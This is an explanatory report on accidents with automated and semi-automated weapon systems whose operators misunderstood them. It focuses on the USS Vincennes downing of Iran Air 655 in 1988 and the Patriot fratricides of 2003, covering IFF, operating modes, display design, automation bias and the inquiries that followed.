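# Automated and semi-automated weapons whose operators did not fully understand them: accidents, causes and remedies

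## What does it mean to use a weapon system without understanding it?

Air-defence missiles, ship combat systems, automatic guns and targeting software automate much of the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. People supervise them, and usually someone either gives the order to fire or can stop the weapon from firing. In some accidents, those people did not know what the machine was doing, which setting it was on or how good its data were, and civilians or friendly forces died.

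In the best-known case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft in descent. In the Iraq war of 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system misclassified two coalition aircraft, and its crews shot them down, killing three people. More recently, people have asked whether operators understand the software that proposes targets for air strikes, and they asked again after a 2026 strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

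Operators need a practical understanding of a weapon system, enough to predict what it will do next and to know when to doubt its output. No operator understands such a system completely, or needs to.

### From radar echo to launch

The engagement sequence is the series of steps from detecting an object to firing at it. The details vary between systems, but missile batteries and warships go through roughly the same steps.

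A weapon system's radar first detects objects by sending out pulses and picking up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. Many echoes come from rain, birds, waves or hills, so a processor discards whatever is too weak or does not move like an aircraft. The operator rarely sees the raw echoes or how they are filtered. The screen shows only what remains, and filtering can continue after that. Aegis, for example, has a rule named Drop-Track that removes tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for clutter.

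When several echoes in a row fit one moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record with a number, position, speed, height and assigned identity. The operator sees a symbol moving across a map and can call up the record. Because the computer infers tracks from echoes, two aircraft in close formation may share one track, and an aircraft whose echo fades for a while may come back under a new number. The symbols for these tracks look like any others on the screen.

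Next, a person or a program has to give the track an identity, typically friend, unknown or hostile. Radar does not measure hostility, so they have to infer it from where the object is, how it flies, what signals it gives off and whether it answers an electronic challenge. The display shows the result as the shape or colour of the symbol, which by itself does not show how strong the evidence was.

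The next step is the decision to fire. The computer works out which tracks threaten the defended place, ranks them, and calculates whether a missile can reach each one and how long it will stay within reach. The operator sees an alert or a ranked list while the time left to fire runs down. Once a person or the software gives the order, the computer selects a launcher, sets an aim point and fires, and the operator sees the track's status change.

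Two of the inputs to identification were central to many accidents. One is identification friend or foe (IFF), an exchange between two radios. An interrogator beside the radar transmits a coded question, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An encrypted military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Airliners reply in unencrypted civil modes, with a four-digit code and usually their altitude. This is weaker evidence because an enemy could imitate it. The interrogator must match each reply to the right track by direction and timing, and in crowded airspace it can assign one aircraft's reply to another's track.

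Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can only identify friends. A contact that does not reply may be an enemy, but it may also be an ally whose transponder has failed or holds yesterday's code, or the interrogator itself may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 US Navy training manual, which warned that the equipment might well be faulty and advised sending aircraft to investigate any contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

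A data link is a radio network that ships, aircraft and batteries use to share tracks and identities, so that a crew can see aircraft beyond the reach of its own radar. Some of the symbols on the crew's screen therefore depend on another unit's sensors and judgment. If two units report the same aircraft at slightly different positions, the network may show two aircraft. It may also merge two aircraft into one. If the link drops out, a display may keep showing the last position received.

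### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

An operating mode is a setting that fixes which steps the machine takes alone and which wait for a person. Identification and firing have separate settings, so a crew can leave the labelling of tracks to software and keep the decision to fire. The comparison of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis by Kahn and colleagues comes to this:

| Setting | What the software does | What the operator does | Name in Patriot | Name in Aegis |
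|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Assigns friend, unknown or hostile | Manual Identification | Manual Identification |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the identity by rule | Monitors the result | Automatic Identification Mode | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threats and alerts the operator | Gives the order to fire | Semiautomatic Engagement Mode | Auto SM doctrine |
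| Automatic engagement | Fires at tracks that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement | Automatic Engagement Mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

Automatic firing exists because some attacks, such as a ballistic missile strike or a salvo of anti-ship missiles, leave people very little time to decide.

A "doctrine" in Aegis is a rule that the crew can switch on or off. The three identification doctrines work singly or together, so there are eight possible combinations, and the geographic area that the IFF doctrine covers can also vary. One word may therefore not be enough to describe the ship's mode. The setting can also change which evidence is used to identify a track. According to Kahn and colleagues, a sailor who identifies a track by hand considers its electronic emissions, while the automatic rule uses location, speed, IFF and course, so anyone who assumed that the software had taken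 emissions into account would be wrong.

Semi-automatic mode keeps a person in the sequence but does not ensure that they exercise judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgment.

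### The official categories

An automated weapon system, in plain terms, is one that can select and engage targets by its own rules once someone has switched it on in the right mode. A semi-automated one does part of the work, such as detecting, classifying or recommending, and leaves the decision to engage to a person. US policy draws much the same line with the word "autonomous". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains three definitions:

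- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify them, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile home. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group; a type of tank is not.

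Under these definitions, Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic engagement mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic engagement mode, so changing a setting changes its category. For purposes of approval, the directive treats a system with both kinds of mode as autonomous. Policy can also change a weapon's category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The company's chief executive says that in practice the operator must approve each attack, which puts a person "in the loop". The definitions may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive.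 It is not clear whether a new edition has appeared.

A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence for its operators to misunderstand it. Most of the weapons in the accident record are older and simpler than the phrase "AI weapons" suggests. Aegis and Patriot were in service by the late 1980s, and they classify what they detect by rules that engineers wrote in advance. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks enemy radars, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defence official who said that not all future systems will use AI either.

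Decision-support systems, which gather data and suggest or rank options for a human decision, fit these categories badly. The directive covers only weapons, and a program that lists buildings to bomb carries no warhead. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Whether or not it legally counts as one, the person who approves an entry on such a list depends on a machine's classification much as a Patriot operator does.

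### Five things an operator may not know

The things operators don't know about these weapons fall roughly into five categories, and a real accident will often involve more than one. The examples are invented.

1. The rules by which the machine classifies. A battery's software labels as a cruise missile anything that flies low, fast and straight toward the base. The crew believes that it also compares the size of the echo. A friendly jet with a damaged radio comes home low, fast and straight.
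2. The machine's present mode. An officer sets a ship's system to automatic engagement during an alert at two in the morning and forgets to mention it when the watch changes. Her relief sees a threat alert and takes his time over it, on the assumption that nothing will fire until he consents.
3. Whether its sensors and links are working. The IFF interrogator has failed, and the console shows "no reply" for every aircraft, exactly as it would if none of them had answered.
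4. Where its data came from and how old they are. A targeting list gives a warehouse as a militia depot. The entry is two years old, the militia has left and families now shelter there. The analyst's screen shows coordinates and a priority score but no date.
5. The limits of its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. An anti-drone gun passed its trials in flat desert. In a mountain valley, reflections from the slopes produce tracks of objects that do not exist, and the manual has nothing on valleys.

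The engineers could have told the operator the classification rules, and the previous watch could have told the operator the mode, but quite possibly nobody knew about the valley. Some of this knowledge could have been on the screen, and Directive 3000.09 accordingly requires interfaces that make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use three terms to describe what follows from such gaps. A mental model is what an operator believes about how the system works and what it will do next. A wrong model may work for years until conditions arise in which it gives a wrong prediction. Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can have an accurate mental model and still lose situation awareness, for instance by following one track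 so closely that he misses a change in another. Mode confusion means acting as if the system were in a different mode from the one it is in, as the relief officer did.

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alarm went off. Experimenters have studied the tendency in both trained operators and novices. It differs from ignorance. A tired expert may defer to a display that she has good reason to doubt, and a careful, unbiased operator will still go wrong if the faulty display is his only evidence. People can also make the opposite error and disregard a machine that is right, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret the Vincennes case.

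### What falls outside

Directive 3000.09 defines "failure" broadly, to include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, human error and faulty human-machine interaction. Any of these can lead to what it calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Only some of these failures involve an operator who misunderstood the weapon.

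A pure malfunction does not count as using a weapon without understanding it. If a short circuit launches a missile while the crew has done everything correctly and has an accurate picture of the system, better understanding would not have prevented the launch. A hidden fault does count if the crew goes on relying on the broken part, as with the failed interrogator above. A deliberate unlawful attack does not count, because the attackers know what they are hitting and intend to hit it. A commander who strikes despite knowing that his target data are out of date is a harder case. He understands the system well enough, and the question is whether he was reckless.

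Ordinary misidentification is the hardest error to separate from a misunderstanding of the weapon system. A soldier who fires on a friendly truck at dusk has misjudged only the truck. If the soldier relies on a console to identify the truck, the mistake may concern the truck, the console or both. A workable test is whether the crew would probably have held fire if they had accurately understood the machine's rules, mode, condition, data and limits. The Vincennes is a borderline case, because its combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while its crew, under extreme stress, reported a descent.

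## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

The crew of the Vincennes fired because they believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at their ship. The aircraft was an Airbus in a normal climb, and the ship's Aegis system recorded the climb correctly. Nobody has fully explained why several trained people reported that the plane was descending.

Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the report of a Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty had the ship's magnetic tapes, from which engineers reconstructed the radar tracks, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not record what the captain and two of his senior officers called up on their own displays. Fogarty relied mainly on people's memories of what was said inside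 the ship.

### From the gunboats to the launch

In July 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf. On the morning of 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats near merchant ships, and the Navy sent the cruiser Vincennes north to investigate. At about 9:15 by the ship's clock, which ran half an hour behind Iran's, one of the boats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The two American ships closed in at high speed. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes asked for permission to fire on the gunboats at 9:39, received it at 9:41 and opened fire at 9:43.

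Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 9:47, 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters used the same airfield. The cruiser's radar picked up the aircraft almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder was sending the civil code 6760, and the ship's main computer never held any other IFF code for it. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The radar did not measure size, so the Airbus looked the same as a fighter. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the different time zones of Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure.

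At about 9:50 the identification supervisor saw a different reply on his IFF indicator, a Mode II reply with the code 1100. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screen. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

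Rogers's air-defence adviser told the task force commander in Bahrain that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link to check the identification himself. Around this time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

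The Vincennes began its radio warnings at 9:49, first on a military distress frequency (243 MHz) and then on a civil one (121.5 MHz). According to UPI (1988), experts from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that later investigated, counted seven warnings on the military frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive, and four on the civil frequency, which Iran Air told its crews to monitor at all times. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers. Even if he was listening, he might not have known that the warnings were for him. Those on the civil frequency addressed an unknown aircraft on a stated course, and those on the military frequency eventually addressed an "Iranian fighter". Of the warnings that Fogarty described in detail, only one included the airliner's code,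 and it came from the frigate USS Sides less than a minute before the launch.

When the aircraft came within 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar signals that a fighter would normally send out. But from about this point, operators began to report that the aircraft was losing height. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, was the most insistent. He called out ranges and heights on the voice circuit whenever he found a gap, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Rogers's adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

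| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | "Decreasing" |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet |

Rogers turned the firing key at 9:54. The ship launched two missiles when the aircraft was ten miles away, and they hit it eight miles away at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died. That evening the ship still reported that it had shot down an F-14, at 7,800 feet and descending.

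Fogarty matched one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. So some of the descent the crew remembered probably happened after the launch. That does not explain the crew's reports of a descent before the launch.

### What the displays contributed

Fogarty's report rated the performance of Aegis as excellent, but traced the false F-14 reading to the way the supervisor's IFF indicator worked. The indicator displayed replies from a window of distance called a range gate. When the supervisor selected an aircraft, the gate went to that aircraft's position and stayed there until he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate remained over the airfield as the airliner flew toward the ship, so the indicator still displayed replies from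 the airfield.

A military aircraft parked there could have sent the Mode II reply. That morning, layers of air near the sea surface were bending radio signals along it, so they could travel unusually far. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, called this plausible but said that nobody could verify the source. Fogarty accepted that the supervisor had matched the reply to the wrong aircraft, and he asked the Navy to find a way to make the gate follow the selected track. This is the clearest example in the case of an operator misunderstanding his equipment. He thought he was seeing replies from the aircraft he had selected, but the equipment was receiving them from a place that aircraft had left.

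The ship's displays made height needlessly hard to read. The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed each track's position, course, speed and identity, but could not show height in real time. An operator had to find it among about a dozen numbers in a small text readout on his console. The readout did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so he had to remember an earlier height and compare it with the current one. Fogarty recommended an option to show height on the large screens. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending".

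Fogarty also thought that the tactical information coordinator might have confused height with range, or called out ranges that his listeners mistook for heights. The details fit this fairly well. According to Crist, the coordinator said the aircraft was descending at 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who heard the ranges "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet would infer that rate. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away.

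The change of track number is more contentious. Ships that share a data link need a common number for each aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the Sides had it as 4131, so the Vincennes's computer switched to 4131. The number 4474 later referred to a different aircraft, and an operator who called it up at about 9:52 got data for one 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Later analysts have suggested that crew members who remembered the old number read the wrong aircraft's data.

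Fogarty acknowledged the change of number but rejected a mix-up on the data link as the explanation, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. An operator could still have typed in an out-of-date number. Some of the crew remembered a speed of about 445 knots when the airliner was doing about 380, which may be a sign that this happened. However, the computer dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so the last and most urgent reports of descent probably did not come from that track.

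Another, less discussed display problem was that the screen showed the airliner's route as a single line, slightly west of the true centreline. The real corridor was 20 miles wide, and the airliner was only about three and a half miles from its centre. Rogers still took this distance as a sign that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had watched kept to the middle. Crowe thought this a minor point, because an attacker might well choose to fly in a civil corridor.

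### Scenario fulfilment and the Stark

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty applied this mainly to the tactical information coordinator, who had heard "F-14" and so expected an attacking fighter to descend toward the ship.

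The crew had reasons to expect an Iranian air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with the US Navy in April, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around 4 July. An Iranian patrol aircraft was also flying to the west, well placed to guide an attacker. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those challenges were a poor guide to how many airliners were flying, because at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani control centre in a single week that July.

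The crew of Vincennes, like everyone in the Gulf fleet, also knew what had happened to USS Stark. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked that frigate by mistake, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the attack among the main influences on Rogers's decision.

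Scenario fulfilment is a reasonable explanation of the coordinator's behaviour, but it is hard to test because it could explain almost any misreading by someone who expected an attack. Misheard ranges would have produced similar reports. Both may have happened, since people who expected a dive would have been less likely to question a report of one.

In Kahn and colleagues' view, the crew disregarded a machine that was right. Fogarty came close to this view when he wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. But the crew first labelled the aircraft an F-14 because of a reading from another machine, the IFF indicator, which they accepted too easily. The two machines gave conflicting information, and the crew believed the one that matched what they expected.

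It is also unclear how much the false reports affected the decision. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been "unidentified assumed hostile". It was also flying straight at the ship, and nobody aboard was answering.

Events aboard the frigate Sides count against Crowe's view. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, by David Evans, describes them, drawing heavily on interviews with the ship's captain, David Carlson. The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and shared its tracks by data link. Carlson also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, yet he correctly judged it no threat. It was slow and climbing, it sent out no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a surface ship. When he heard that Rogers meant to fire, he assumed that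 an Aegis cruiser must have information he lacked. Operators in his control room had recognised the code of a pilgrim flight, but he did not learn this in time. Carlson was not in a gunfight, though, and the aircraft was not flying at his ship.

### The Navy, ICAO and the critics

Fogarty concluded that nobody had been negligent and recommended no discipline. Crist nonetheless issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-defence adviser for failing to check the information he passed on. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for letting an airliner take off toward a gunfight. Such inquiries often blame the operators, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written from leaked findings before the report came out, reported that this one had blamed them rather than Aegis.

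The report corrected the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the press that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. He was repeating the crew's mistaken account, which had been passed up the chain of command.

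ICAO agreed with the Navy that the shootdown was accidental. *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) reproduces the ICAO Council's resolution of March 1989, which attributed the "accidental destruction" of the airliner to events and to errors in identification. Iran had asked the Council to condemn the shootdown and recognise it as an international crime, but the Council only deplored it and restated its policy of condemning attacks on civil aircraft. It also urged states to coordinate civil and military activity better and to identify civil aircraft properly. *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records that the airliner's crew were qualified and showed no sign of being physically or psychologically unfit. Crowe had been harsher, calling their failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer "significantly negligent".

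Critics focus mostly on events before the airliner took off. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989) reported that Carlson had argued in a naval magazine in September 1989 that the Vincennes had probably provoked the fight with the gunboats. In the month before the shootdown, he had come to think that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Sailors on the Sides had nicknamed the cruiser "Robocruiser" after a tense encounter with an Iranian frigate on 2 June, when headquarters ordered Rogers to back off.

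Evans reports that the cruiser's helicopter pilot testified to flying within two to three miles of the gunboats, although his orders were to stay four miles away. At about 9:40 the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which the public version of Fogarty's report omitted. In Fogarty's account, Rogers asked for permission to fire because two boats had turned toward the American ships. According to Evans, the boats turned toward the Vincennes only at 9:42, a minute after Rogers had permission. Crowe confirmed the time of 9:42 to Congress in 1992, then told the members that he would not confuse them with times.

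Rogers replied that he had gone north to bring his helicopter back under the protection of the ship's missiles. Evans finds this hard to accept, because the helicopter could fly away three times as fast as the ship could steam toward it, and the missiles already covered it. The Pentagon argued more broadly that Iran's conduct had been unconscionable and that the captain had acted reasonably, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Fogarty also found that the boats had fired on both American ships during the fight.

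The critics seem to be right about the order of events, since Crowe confirmed the crucial time. Their case does not explain the mistaken readings, but it does mean that the captain's own choices may have been partly why the crew had so little time and so strongly expected an attack. A better IFF indicator would not have given them more time or weakened that expectation.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

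When he released the findings, Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had asked for research into stress among the crews of modern warships. The Navy later set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando ran it jointly. The researchers gave teams air-defence problems to solve in a six-station laboratory that imitated the control room of an Aegis cruiser.

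Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced decision makers with existing equipment in scenarios of intense peacekeeping operations close to a coast, much like the situation in the Gulf. The researchers concluded that the existing systems did not support these decision makers well, and built a prototype with six display modules.

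The design drew on two ideas about how experienced people decide. In recognition-primed decision making, a person matches the situation to a familiar pattern and takes the action that usually goes with it. This is fast, but it goes wrong when the situation only resembles the pattern. In explanation-based reasoning, a person builds a story that accounts for the evidence and checks it against any evidence that does not fit. The prototype was meant to support both and to reduce how much an officer had to remember. On the Vincennes, support for explanation-based reasoning might have shown officers the steady climb, the civil code and the absence of radar signals next to the label "F-14".

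The baseline finding is a criticism of the old displays, but establishing that the new ones reduce errors requires comparing similar teams with and without them. Training complicates the comparison, because a well-drilled team may cope with a poor display. Seven years into the programme, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described research still being planned to produce guidelines for combining the new displays with training. In a separate experiment, training significantly changed tactical teams' performance, but the effect of stress level was inconclusive. This is only weak evidence against Fogarty's emphasis on stress, because a laboratory cannot reproduce a gunfight in which the crew might die.

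## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the Iraq war of 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system misclassified a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter as incoming missiles. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who disregarded their combat system's correct reading of the airliner's height, the Patriot crews accepted their system's error. They had little other information to check the classifications against, and the Army had trained them to trust the software. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking it.

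Patriot's task in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed the system's performance. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the software classified it as a missile.

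In each battery, two soldiers sit at consoles in a truck-mounted compartment. They report to a battalion command centre, where officers can see tracks from several batteries and order those batteries to fire.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss.

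The Patriot software identified hostile missiles by how they flew and by other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

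A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had tested its IFF before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches, yet there is no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any IFF signal during the mission. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes.

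The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought this might explain the missing codes. They also thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the track, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Army had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

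Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry said about one minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, offers this figure as an example of the deadlines for ballistic missiles, but the software had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The inquiry's figure is probably the best, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

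The British and American investigators also emphasized different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, points to a descent much steeper than a normal landing. The RAF inquiry, however, found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' locations.

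According to the inquiry, the battery's crew were fully trained, but their training focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or about false alarms. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, however, called the crew inexperienced. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, looks for the causes in how the aircraft, the battery and their commands interacted.

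### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of weapons testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. Allied aircrews were already nervous about Patriot. Several had taken evasive action and made frantic radio calls to get a battery to break its lock, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

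Apparently nobody was at the consoles to stop the battery if it was about to fire. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had taken cover and left the battery to run automatically, and that the radar had identified the F-16 as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) also describes an unattended battery, under Iraqi mortar fire, but suggests that the software recognised the F-16 as friendly, so it is unclear whether the battery would have fired.

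### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how this precaution failed on 2 April.

That night two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A battery reported one of them to the battalion command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre also classified it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing one real missile.

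The battalion's tactical director then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. This was a clear case of mode confusion. The precaution had made it possible by turning an order to get ready into an order to fire. Central Command's summary says simply that the centre ordered two missiles launched. The missiles killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

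*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the crew saw. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion, but he had left by the night of the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for it. The screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The operators could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone did so. It is not clear what part the identification friend or foe (IFF) system played.

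About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said the battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the predicted danger and waited to examine the flight data. If this is right, a Patriot crew could catch the misclassification when it had time to check the data.

There is still disagreement about what the software had detected. Hawley says that there was no missile and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The battery launched one of the newest Patriot missiles, which uses its own seeker to find its target as it closes in, and the seeker found the F/A-18. The Army's own history of the war also names interference as a possible cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. In the Arms Control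 Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Coyle said that the radar could tell an aircraft from a missile, but that the software might not have been using the radar's data properly.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, proposes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that false missiles can appear when two similar radars in the same mode track one object. A radar that timed the echo of the other radar's pulse would put the object in the wrong place. Postol had no access to the batteries' data. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators had little data for testing any theory. If the radars were interfering with one another, the agreement between batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because the same fault could have misled both.

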